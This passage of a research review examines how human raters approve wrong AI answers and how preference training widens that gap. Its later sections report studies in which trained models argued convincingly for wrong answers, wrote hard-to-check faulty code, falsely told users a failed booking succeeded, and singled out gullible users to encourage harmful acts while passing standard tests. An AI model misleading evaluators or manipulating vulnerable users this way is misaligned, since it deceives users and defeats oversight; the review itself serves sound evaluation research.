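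Detecting smaller effects takes far more outputs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the usual calculation for tests of AI models. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the conventional 5% significance level, the effect has to be about 2.8 times the standard error. Detecting 5 points would need a standard error of about 1.8 points, less than a quarter of the present one. Because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, this takes about 22 times as many outputs, or roughly 6,500 per release. Each output needs a reference answer and verdicts from both a novice and an expert. For comparison, Miller calculates that about 970 questions are enough to detect a 3-point difference between two models' accuracy, in a test where every question counts towards the estimate and there are only two rates to estimate.

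Researchers can get a more precise estimate from the same number of outputs by deliberately including more wrong ones, which the reference answers already identify. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured approval before and after preference training in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They first sampled 200 questions that both versions of the model had got right or both had got wrong, balanced between the two outcomes. They then added 50 questions that only one version had got right, and reweighted the ratings to recover the overall approval and correctness rates. In the invented example, making half of the 300 outputs wrong would cut the standard error only modestly, from about 8 points to 7, and raters who see more errors than usual may become stricter.

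Wen and colleagues also calculated F using only the questions that both versions got wrong. This keeps the later version from looking more convincing merely because it fails on different questions. It also leaves fewer questions to analyze, at most 90 of the 300 in the example and only about 36 if the two releases make their errors independently. The errors themselves can still differ, since one version may misread a question where the other invents a fact.

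Having both groups rate the same outputs also makes the difference between their rates more precise. An error that fools novices is more likely than other errors to fool experts, so some of the chance variation in which errors were sampled cancels when one group's rate is subtracted from the other's. The 8-point figure ignores this, which makes it a little too large. It is too small if the questions come in related batches, such as several about the same document. Miller found that allowing for such batches tripled the standard error on one reading test.

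### What more raters can and cannot fix

When there are few wrong outputs, having more people rate each one averages out differences in which novice saw which error. But it doesn't add new kinds of error, so the benefit of adding raters soon diminishes.

Miller works through a case that fits the novices in the first release quite well. If the outputs range evenly from errors that fool nobody to errors that fool everyone, a second rating of each output cuts the variance by a third and four ratings cut it by half. No number of ratings cuts it by more than two thirds, because the remainder comes from which errors ended up in the sample. (Miller's example concerns repeated answers from a model, but the arithmetic is the same.)

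Published advice conflicts on whether to spend a fixed budget on more items or more ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that up to 100 ratings per item can make comparisons between models more reproducible than spreading the same number of ratings over more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) finds that rating a set of documents once gives more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. The answer probably depends on what the study measures. Many ratings per item help show how opinion on that item divides, but F is a plain average over outputs, so rating a new output improves the estimate more than rating an old one again.

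That holds only if a new output costs no more than a new rating. Here it costs more, because each new output needs a reference answer. If establishing that answer costs as much as 50 ratings, the best design under Miller's assumptions has about ten raters per output.

The raters are also a sample. Suppose individual novices' false approval rates typically differ from the novice average by 10 points. The average for a study with five novices will then typically be about 4.5 points off, even if they rate 6,500 outputs. Having the same people judge both releases, in mixed order, removes each person's constant leniency from the change between releases. It doesn't remove the error that arises when the new release raises false approval much more for some novices than for others.

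For this reason the analysis needs random effects for both raters and outputs. In a simple version, the chance of approval on the z scale is an average for that group, release and correctness, plus one adjustment for the rater and another for the output:

z(chance of approval) = average for group, release and correctness + rater + output

Random adjustments treat these raters and outputs as draws from larger populations, as Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do for numerical scores in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*. The results apply only to the people in the study if the model omits the rater adjustment, and only to the errors in the study if it omits the output adjustment. Since the question is how much novices change between releases, the model should also let each rater change by a different amount.

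Ignoring which rater gave each rating makes results look more certain than they are. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used real datasets that record who gave each rating to simulate comparisons between a model and a copy they had made worse by scrambling some of its responses. One dataset contains 350 conversations, all rated for safety by the same 123 people. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy (the chance of seeing one so large if the models were equal) was 0.019 when the simulation ignored who had rated what and 0.045 when it accounted for this. On a set of social media comments, accounting for raters increased the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500. Pandita and colleagues note that studies usually collect only three to five ratings per item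 and often don't record who gave them, so this correction can't be made afterwards.

### Verdicts, preferences and confidence

All of this assumes that raters say whether each output is correct. Only yes/no verdicts give F directly, and much human feedback on AI models takes another form.

In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers and picks the better one. If exactly one is correct, the share of right choices measures sensitivity. Under the usual assumptions, the novices in the example would pick the correct answer 77% of the time with the first release and 70% with the second. But picking the better answer requires no threshold for approval, so the comparison can't show the novices' increased leniency, which caused most of their extra false approvals. If both answers are wrong, the rater still has to choose one, and the choice doesn't show whether the rater would have accepted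 either. Public votes on Arena, a website where users compare models' answers, have the same limit, and usually nobody has established which of those answers are correct.

Confidence ratings give more information than yes/no verdicts. A five-point scale has four possible cut-offs between approval and rejection, each with its own T and F. Plotting the four pairs shows how well a group discriminates across levels of leniency, and it tests the assumption of equal spread, which yes/no verdicts cannot test. Any single F still depends on the cut-off. Wen and colleagues let raters choose 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% confidence that an output was correct, and counted anything above 50% as approval. Also counting 50% ("unsure") as approval would have raised T and F, possibly by different amounts for the two versions of the model.

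The numbers on a scale may also mean different things to different people, or under different rules. Wen and colleagues paid raters in a way that discouraged them from choosing 50%, and warn against reading the ratings as true probabilities. Li and colleagues had 12 graduate students and six AI models score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and agreement between people and models varied with the scale even after allowing for its length. A study across releases should therefore keep the same scale and payment rules throughout. It can also ask raters for a yes/no verdict before their confidence, so that they set the cut-off themselves.

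## What raters rely on when they approve wrong answers

The false approval rate doesn't explain why raters approve wrong answers. A rater can check the content, such as by looking up a dose, redoing a calculation or comparing a claim with what they already know. A rater who can't do this, or doesn't bother, can still judge by surface signs, namely the answer's fluency, length, confidence, references and the reputation of its source. Most raters probably do some of both.

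### Surface signs and the elaboration likelihood model

Judging an answer by surface signs is often sensible when a person wrote it. Someone who explains a tax rule clearly and cites the right statute usually knows the subject, because that is hard to fake. Language models can easily produce the same signs whether or not the content is right. AIhub's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026) describes a test in which researchers repeatedly asked chatbots for ten scientific references. No chatbot produced a fully accurate list in 25 attempts, and some of the papers did not exist. A list of references is therefore weaker evidence of research in a chatbot's answer than in a textbook.

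An answer's tone can have a similar effect. Workplace Insight's *ChatGPT produces half-baked answers most of the time* (2024) covers a Purdue University study of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions. Over half the answers contained misinformation, but people tended to trust them because they were polite and well written. The error rate is long out of date, though readers may still like politeness just as much. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that Penn State researchers found people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". One of the researchers, S. Shyam Sundar, suggests that a conversational reply seems tailored to the user's question.

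In the 1980s, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo described the two ways of reaching a verdict in a theory of persuasion called the *elaboration likelihood model*. "Elaboration" means thinking carefully about the arguments in a message. People do this when they have both the motivation and the ability. When they lack either, they rely more on simple cues, such as who is speaking or how many arguments there are.

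In a 1981 experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman told university students about a proposal for a compulsory final exam. Students who expected to sit the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments. Those who heard that it would start in ten years, after they had left, responded more to whether the proposal came from a high-school class or a commission led by a Princeton professor. This experiment varied motivation. In 1976, Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock had varied ability by distracting students while they listened to a message. Distraction made weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less so.

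The theory predicts that raters who are less able to check AI answers will rely more on surface signs. The ability to check also depends on the task. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who evaluated several models' answers in three rounds relied more on fluency, structure and plausible citations as the tasks became denser. The researchers also changed the evaluation forms between rounds, so density may not be the only cause.

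A simple calculation shows how this could produce different false approval rates. Let k be the chance that a rater finds an error by checking, and s the chance that a wrong answer looks good enough to approve if the rater doesn't find the error. The false approval rate is then:

F = (1 − k)·s

Suppose 70% of wrong answers look good enough. Novices who find 20% of errors approve 56% of wrong answers, while experts who find 80% approve 14%. If the answers become more polished and 90% of the wrong ones look good enough, the rates rise to 72% and 18%. The novices' rate rises by 16 points and the experts' by only 4, so if approval works this way, the change is much easier to detect among novices. It would not necessarily appear earlier among them, because both rates rise at the same time and by the same proportion.

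The calculation assumes that experts who miss an error are as easily impressed as novices. It also assumes that experts who can check an answer will do so, but under the elaboration likelihood model they may not.

### Wrong suggestions to radiologists at three levels of experience

The closest existing experiment with three groups comes from breast cancer screening. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, part of a standard system for classifying findings in breast images. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

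The table shows how often each group chose the correct category. The last column gives the researchers' measure of how far readers followed suggestions that were too high.

| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Drop (points) | Bias towards high suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 | 4.0 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 | 2.4 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 | 1.2 |

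With correct suggestions, the three groups were almost equally accurate. A study that used only correct suggestions would have concluded that experience hardly mattered.

When the suggestions were wrong, the moderately experienced radiologists did almost as badly as the inexperienced ones. The five-point difference could easily be chance, since there were 27 radiologists in total and scores varied a lot within both groups (the standard deviations were about 12 and 14 points). But the moderately experienced radiologists followed suggestions that were too high significantly less. They may have distrusted a suggestion enough to move towards the right category without reaching it, which would reduce their bias but not make their answer correct. Or suggestions that were too low may have done them more harm.

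The very experienced radiologists did much better than the others but still lost 45% of their accuracy. They averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's news report *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. Dratsch said it was surprising that the wrong suggestions affected even them. One explanation, based on the elaboration likelihood model, is that these readers could check the suggestions but relaxed after ten correct ones. Dratsch warned that automation bias, the tendency to favour suggestions from automated systems, could become a problem in screening because the work is so repetitive.

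The system showed a category and a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the image that readers could turn off, but gave no argument for its suggestions. The less experienced readers still did much worse when it was wrong, so a difference between novices and experts doesn't require persuasive writing, let alone persuasion that a model has learned in training. A wide gap among novices is therefore weaker evidence for the third claim of the early-warning hypothesis.

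In the set of 40, 70% of the suggestions were correct. If every wrong reading after a wrong suggestion counts as approval of that suggestion, the gap between approval and correctness is roughly 10 points for the inexperienced group, 9 for the moderately experienced group and 4 for the very experienced group. These are upper limits, since a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and then choose a different wrong category.

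Dratsch and colleagues compared correct suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading, so each drop combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If inexperienced radiologists would have scored 60% alone, correct suggestions raised their score by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. The experts' drop may be smaller partly because they needed less help.

### Specialists and other physicians reading chest X-rays

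A larger experiment found a less clear difference. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each physician saw eight cases with a suggested diagnosis, and the advice was wrong in two of them, chosen at random for each physician. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half the physicians believed it came from an AI system and half believed it came from an experienced radiologist. The physicians rated the advice and then gave their own diagnosis.

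Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about the same amount in both groups. Radiologists' accuracy was 40.1 points lower with wrong advice than with correct advice, and the other physicians' was 37.5 points lower, so expertise gave no protection on this measure.

But the radiologists started from a higher level of accuracy. Each physician had exactly two cases with wrong advice. Among radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both, 28% got both right, and the rest got one right, so they were correct in about 50% of these cases. Among the other physicians, 42% misdiagnosed both, 17% got both right, and the rest got one right, so they were correct in about 38%. Adding back the drops in accuracy gives about 90% for radiologists and 75% for the others when the advice was correct.

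If each diagnosis counts as a verdict on the advice, the radiologists approved at most 50% of the wrong advice and the other physicians at most 62%. However, the other physicians also rejected about 25% of the correct advice, compared with 10% for the radiologists. Since three quarters of the advice was correct, the gap between approval and correctness is at most about +5 points for the radiologists and −3 for the other physicians. The other physicians probably approved more errors, but their gap is negative because they also rejected many correct diagnoses.

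Physicians' ratings of the advice also differed from how they used it. Radiologists rated wrong advice one point lower than correct advice, whereas the other physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower. Expertise therefore made a clear difference if approval means a favourable rating, but a much smaller one if it means acting on the advice. People who rate AI answers for training usually give only an opinion, so the quality ratings are probably the better comparison here, although the diagnosis matters more when a doctor uses an AI system with patients.

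The physicians' reaction to the supposed source doesn't fit the elaboration likelihood model well. Under that model, less able raters should depend more on the source's reputation, but only the radiologists rated advice clearly lower when they thought it came from an AI. They still followed it just as often. Two years later, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) tested only correct advice in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. The AI label no longer had a significant effect on either group's ratings, but it made radiologists more confident in their own diagnoses, by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale. It had almost no effect on the other physicians' confidence. Experts can evidently respond to a label too, though not always in the same direction.

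Physicians' use of visual explanations in the 2023 study gives the theory some support. Marking the relevant area on the X-ray raised non-specialists' accuracy by 5.7 points and their rating of the advice by 0.24 points. For radiologists, the increases were 3.4 and 0.11 points, neither statistically significant. The difference between the groups is modest, and a significant result in one group but not the other doesn't establish that the groups differ. The marks also showed physicians where to look, which can help a non-specialist examine the content if the mark is in the right place.

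### When people have little to check against

Non-experts sometimes have nothing to check an answer against. A careful rater should then decline to judge it, but an AI answer seems to make people less willing to decline. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that rarely appear in online text, so the AI model they used was almost always wrong. In most experiments, participants in the AI condition could choose whether to ask for the model's advice.

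In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those with access to it declined 6%. In a repeat with prewritten wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the second study, when participants were not paid for accuracy, those with AI got fewer questions right than those without it (10% versus 28%) but were more confident on average (76 versus 30).

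Motivation explains some of this. In the third study, some participants earned ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and saw a reminder of this before every question. Among people with access to AI, payment reduced requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six and raised accuracy from 11% to 16%. It also raised the share of questions they declined from 2% to 8%, but people without AI declined 41% under the same payment. Larger penalties might do more. In the fourth study, the advice appeared automatically, and without payment only 1% of answers were "I don't know", so the advice made people decline less often even when they hadn't asked for it.

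The participants weren't rating the AI's answers, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not compare groups of different expertise. Participants might also have passed on the AI's suggestion as the best available guess without believing it, although the high confidence makes that unlikely to be the full explanation. Still, the results suggest that when a study lets raters answer "unsure", novices may rarely do so once they have seen an answer, even if they cannot judge it. Asking them for a verdict or their own answer before they see the AI's would show how much they already knew.

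### Contrary evidence from medical advice

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, found little sign that confident wording makes wrong advice more convincing. Confident wording should have this effect if surface signs drive approval. They showed 115 people 15 short chatbot conversations about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and fever in children. Ten conversations contained accurate advice and five inaccurate. Of the 15, eight used confident wording and seven tentative. Participants said whether they thought the advice was accurate, whether the chatbot sounded confident and whether they would follow the advice.

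On average, 75% of participants agreed that accurate advice was accurate, and 23% said the same of inaccurate advice. Two thirds of the advice was accurate, so the approval–correctness gap is about −9 points if neutral answers count as not approving. These members of the public were too strict overall, unlike the laypeople in the study by Shekar and colleagues. Participants' self-rated health literacy was not significantly related to their trust in the advice.

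The plausibility of a wrong answer seems to have mattered more than how confidently it was worded. On average, 31% of participants agreed with the tentative wrong answers and 17% with the confident ones. The topics differed, so this doesn't mean that hedging makes errors more convincing. Of the five answers, the one with the most agreement, at 36%, dismissed a headache with disturbed vision as "probably just eye strain or dehydration". The one with the least, at 11%, told the user to ignore heartburn because it is never dangerous.

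The participants' ratings of how confident the chatbot sounded support the same conclusion. Average ratings were nearly identical for confident and tentative wording, at 4.9 and 5.0 out of 7. But all five inaccurate answers scored between 3.9 and 4.3, while all ten accurate ones scored between 4.8 and 5.8. People may have judged the content first and then heard more confidence in the advice they agreed with. If so, an answer sounds confident partly because people approve of it, rather than the other way round. Asking raters afterwards why they trusted an answer would then be a poor way to find out which of its features influenced them.

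These results are evidence against the simple view that laypeople approve anything that sounds confident, but they don't rule out an effect of tone. Participants didn't perceive the tentative answers as less confident, so the study hardly tested what happens when they do. Denecke and Gabarron also didn't write versions of each answer that differed only in tone, and they classified the advice as accurate or inaccurate themselves, without a clinician. Most people know a little about chest pain and fever, so the participants may have been able to check more of the advice than the word "layperson" implies. A better test would give novices and experts the same error in a confident and a tentative version, after confirming that other people notice the difference in tone.

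### Whether the gap narrows steadily with expertise

Under the first claim of the early-warning hypothesis, the approval–correctness gap is wider among non-experts. The evidence is better for a narrower claim, that people with less expertise are more likely to accept wrong answers. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than their less experienced colleagues, and in the X-ray experiment, radiologists resisted wrong advice somewhat better than other physicians. Neither experiment asked people to rate a language model's written answers. Berger and colleagues found no such difference between low and high performers, so the pattern may not hold on every task.

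The gap between approval and correctness is less predictable, because rejected correct answers offset approved wrong ones. Non-experts who are unsure of themselves or wary of chatbots may reject so many correct answers that their gap is small or negative, as happened with the less specialized physicians.

There is also little reason to expect a steady decline from novice to expert. In the mammography experiment, most of the improvement came between moderate and long experience, although bias towards high suggestions fell more evenly across the three groups. The three physicians in the study by Krichevsky and colleagues didn't follow a steady order either.

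The differences a study finds between novices, intermediates and experts probably depend heavily on which errors it includes. An error that contradicts a first-year textbook should separate novices from intermediates but not intermediates from experts, since both would catch it. An error that only long practice reveals would fool both novices and intermediates. Gaube and colleagues (2021) included two cases of this harder kind, in which the correct diagnosis depended on looking behind the heart or at the tops of the lungs, where readers often miss disease. Wrong advice was particularly harmful in these cases. The mix of easy and subtle errors could make expertise appear to help gradually or all at once, so researchers should choose errors at several levels of subtlety beforehand and report the false approval rate for each level.

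Developers who replace novices with intermediate raters may remove many obvious errors from the approved answers but almost none of the subtle ones. Before paying for the extra training, a developer could test both groups on answers known to contain subtle errors and see whether the intermediate raters catch more of them.

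## What training on human approval does to the gap

The comparisons so far vary the raters while the model's errors stay the same. Preference training also changes the errors, because the model learns to produce more of what raters approved.

### Two ways to earn approval

When raters' verdicts serve as the reward, the average reward is the approval rate, C·T + (1 − C)·F, where C is the share of answers that are correct, and T and F are the rates at which raters approve correct and wrong answers. Training can raise the average reward by making more answers correct, which raises C, or by making wrong answers easier to approve, which raises F. Wrong answers contribute (1 − C)·F, so their average reward is proportional to the raters' false approval rate and would be zero if the raters approved no errors.

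Raising correctness by one percentage point adds T − F points of approval, while raising false approval by one point adds 1 − C. With the novices from the invented first release (C = 0.60, T = 0.85, F = 0.50), these gains are 0.35 and 0.40, so making wrong answers more convincing raises approval slightly more than being right more often. With the experts (T = 0.90, F = 0.15), the gains are 0.75 and 0.40, so being right more often raises approval almost twice as much as making wrong answers more convincing. What a model learns also depends on which change is easier to make. The incentive to persuade shrinks as models improve, since at 95% correctness an extra point of false approval adds only 0.05 points of approval. It should therefore be strongest on questions the model usually gets wrong.

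T − F also appears in research on training with automatic checkers, such as programs that test code. Many of these training methods compare each answer's score with the average score for the same question. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) shows that with these methods, the push towards correctness is proportional to T − F.

That result assumes a checker is equally likely to approve any wrong answer. A model could learn little from such random mistakes, and they do seem fairly harmless. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model learning to program reached a peak score of 0.892 when the reward approved 5% of bad programs and rejected 5% of good ones. When both error rates were 40%, it still reached 0.851, though each figure comes from about one training run.

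Human mistakes follow patterns, which a model can learn. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested a checker that also approved wrong numerical answers within a certain distance of the right one. Training drove the checker's false approval rate close to 100%. A second version approved errors in only half that range, all on one side of the right answer. The results got worse, apparently because the model learned to overestimate or underestimate. A group's false approval rate before training is therefore a poor guide to the rate afterwards.

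Rejecting correct answers can also reduce overall correctness. According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), this happens whenever training removes correct answers rejected by the checker faster than it adds correct answers the checker accepts. Raters who mark down accurate but badly written answers could have this effect even if they never approve an error.

### Which raters the model learns to satisfy

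If the incentive argument is right, the gap should appear first among raters who resemble the people supplying the reward, since they tend to approve the same errors. Those people are often non-experts. For example, chatbot users who click "thumbs up" have usually asked about something they didn't know. But developers also pay specialists to rate answers, and the prediction changes when the reward comes from them.

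Suppose a hypothetical model writes wrong answers in two styles, one plain and friendly, the other dense and technical. Novices approve 70% of the wrong answers in the plain style and 40% in the technical style, while experts approve 15% and 35%, respectively. At first the model uses each style half the time, so novices approve 55% of its wrong answers and experts approve 25%.

| | Novices' false approval rate | Experts' false approval rate |
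|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55% | 25% |
| After training on novices' approval | 70% | 15% |
| After training on experts' approval | 40% | 35% |

If experts supply the reward, the novices' rate falls while the experts' rate rises, so anyone who watched only the novices would conclude that the model had become less misleading. In practice, novices probably also miss most of the errors that experts miss, in which case training on experts' approval would raise both rates. Neither outcome fits the early-warning hypothesis, which requires the novices' gap to open first.

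Experts who rate in a hurry may approve much the same errors as novices. If the reward model has a weakness that people don't share, the model being trained may learn to exploit it with answers that people reject. Researchers call this *reward hacking* because the reward rises but the answers don't get closer to what the developers wanted. Reward hacking widens the gap between approval and correctness in a rater group only when the answers also fool those raters.

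### Approval before and after training

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens with real people. They used two small models of about seven billion parameters each. One answered QuALITY reading questions, and the other wrote programs for APPS, a set of algorithmic programming problems. People judged each model's outputs before and after preference training, without knowing which version produced them.

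For the reading task, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it separately with two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and a general one trained on users' votes on Arena. They had too few human ratings to build a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) nearly as strongly as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63), and more strongly than actual correctness did (0.49).

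The evaluators were 35 experienced readers (mostly teachers, writers, editors and students) and 10 computer science or electronic engineering students who knew Python. The readers had the story and three minutes per question. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. The researchers had dropped candidates who did badly in a practice round, including some who agreed blindly with the model, so a less selective study might have found higher false approval rates.

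| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| False approval rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Wrong verdicts of either kind | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Rise in approval rate (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators who made more mistakes after training | 71% | 76% | 90% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so the approval–correctness gap grew by almost as much as approval did. If correctness didn't change at all, evaluators would have missed about 11, 8 and 14 more errors per 100 answers. With the task-specific reward, they also rejected about 5 more correct answers per 100, which lowered the approval rate, so the rise in approval understates how much worse their judgments became. They misjudged that model's answers more than half the time.

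The last row shows that the result didn't come from a few gullible evaluators, although the evidence is weakest for programming, which had only ten evaluators (p = 0.049). Evaluators also didn't seem to try less hard. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

Evaluators' comments suggest how the answers fooled them. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but before training the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After training it included plausible statistics, which one evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The untrained model might also switch from defending one answer to defending the other, while the trained model argued consistently for the wrong answer.

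The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. Evaluators had to rely more on their own tests, which the faulty programs tended to pass. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but all of the evaluator's. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to find. The trained model also made fewer of the errors that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

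As a control, the researchers trained models on true correctness and had people judge 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, and false approvals increased much less than before. On the reading task, evaluators often chose "unsure" because training hadn't rewarded the model for explaining itself well. This is good evidence that the flawed reward mattered and that training in general doesn't make errors this convincing.

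These results don't show which raters a model fools first, because Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different ability. Their evaluators had the basic skill for their task, either reading or Python, but not enough time to check everything, so they don't fit neatly into the novice or the expert group.

### A challenge to the reading results

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to extend this work but ended up disputing it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report two serious problems in the code for the reading task. The reward models never saw the story, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded right. The model being trained saw only the beginning, about the first tenth of an average-length story. The researchers used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it classified 86–88% of them as lacking the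 information needed to answer the question.

A model in this position can't learn to be right on most questions, so persuasion is its main way to earn reward. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup with the general reward model, reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as before. They also noticed that each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model in the published code already chose B 88.5% of the time.

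They then gave both the model and the reward model the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and asked for reasoning before the answer. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

Another run kept the newer model and the new instructions but withheld the full story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the reward hacking did not return. The missing story clearly prevented the model from learning to answer correctly, but the original pattern must also have depended on the older model or its instructions. This run therefore doesn't support the critics' claim that the missing information was the entire cause. The critics also count reward hacking only when accuracy falls as the reward rises, so they would exclude a model that learned to make its wrong answers more convincing while its accuracy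 stayed near chance.

Chandna and colleagues report that Wen and colleagues defended the limits as part of the design, since real evaluators also work with shortened texts and limited information. Wen added that judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the full text of the story either. The critics answered that those judges had other aids for checking an argument, and that the published paper didn't mention the restrictions. In their reply, Wen and colleagues also said that many companies still have to shorten texts in training, and they stood by their description of the misleading behavior as unintended. Neither side seems to have published another reply or a new human study since.

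The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the model in training. Hurried raters may well judge an argument without reading the source, and a reward model that can't see the story is an extreme version of such a rater. In the incentive argument's terms, the reward model's T − F is close to zero, so it should reward persuasion over correctness. But developers would normally try to give the model in training the text it has to answer questions about. The reading results therefore show what can happen when a model has almost no way to work out the correct answer, and they probably exaggerate what happens when it can.

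The critics reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. After their fixes, 28% of the answers were still wrong, so nobody knows whether those answers had become more or less convincing to people. The false approval rate can rise during a training run even when correctness also rises.

The programming result is now the stronger evidence, because its reward came from running the code and the model could solve a fair share of the problems. But Chandna and colleagues found flaws in its setup too. It cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code that people struggle to read. They did not retrain this model.

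Later work on programming suggests that flawed tests have a smaller effect. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), stricter checking rejected 8.8% of the programs that had earned a reward, and an audit found that nearly half of those were actually wrong. The paper attributes this to selection rather than learning, presumably meaning that the tests rewarded faulty programs the model would have written anyway. The two easiest tests in a benchmark are a much weaker check than a full but imperfect set, which could explain why the earlier model learned more from them.

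*Machine Bullshit* (2025) has a result closer to the reading task. After preference training, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a simulated marketplace, empty rhetoric, vague wording, unsupported claims and technically true but misleading statements all became more common. These increases in misleading language support the incentive argument, but they don't measure the gap because they don't include people's judgments of verified answers.

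### When the model can tell who is judging

Paid raters are usually anonymous to the model, which can therefore learn only what works on raters in general. Ordinary users reveal a lot about themselves as they talk. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined what a model does with that information. (Micah Carroll is also one of the critics of the reading study, so the dispute there is over the evidence and not over whether the incentive exists.)

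The researchers used one AI model to play the users and trained another on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one scenario, the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed in a way the user couldn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the model mentioned an error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. When a second AI model filtered the worst conversations out of the training data, the trained model stopped making the false claims but tried to talk users out of travelling more often.

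In another scenario, users told a chatbot therapist about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but a few rewarded encouragement, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users were only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognize and encourage them while still giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

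This is a problem for the basic rater study, in which every group judges the same outputs. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time with users who sound like specialists and 60% of the time with users who sound like beginners. If researchers write all the questions in the style of a specialist, neither their novice nor their expert raters will see the worse answers. To catch this, a study has to collect answers to questions worded the way each group would ask them, and calculate correctness separately for novices, intermediates and experts. Averages over all users won't help much, because a 50-point rise in the false approval rate among 2% of users raises the overall rate by only one point, far less than a study of ordinary size can detect.

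Because the users were simulated, the results are limited evidence about people. Gullible users also aren't necessarily novices, since a cardiologist may depend on a chatbot and a layperson may be suspicious of it. Williams and colleagues argue that the feedback only has to be realistic for a small minority of users, which is reasonable given the 2% result, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with human raters of known expertise.

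Developers have since trained on feedback from real users, with results much milder than convincing people of something false. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot in production to attract "Love" reactions, which rose by up to 28%. The model adopted a more positive tone and, under the most aggressive training, said an enthusiastic goodbye in 2.8% of its turns, four times the usual rate.

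### Whether persuasion favors the truth

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that true claims were not consistently easier to argue for than false ones. If they were much easier, the incentive to persuade would matter less, because a model trained to convince people would drift towards accuracy. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model that argued either for or against it. Fact-checking rated 91% of the theories false.

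In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against. The difference in size was not statistically significant. Participants rated the arguments for the theory slightly higher, at 4.11 out of 5 compared with 3.84. The standard version of GPT-4o performed much the same. However, arguing against a theory was more likely to change someone's belief by 40 points or more (16% of participants compared with 7%), and a correction afterwards more than reversed the effect of the false arguments.

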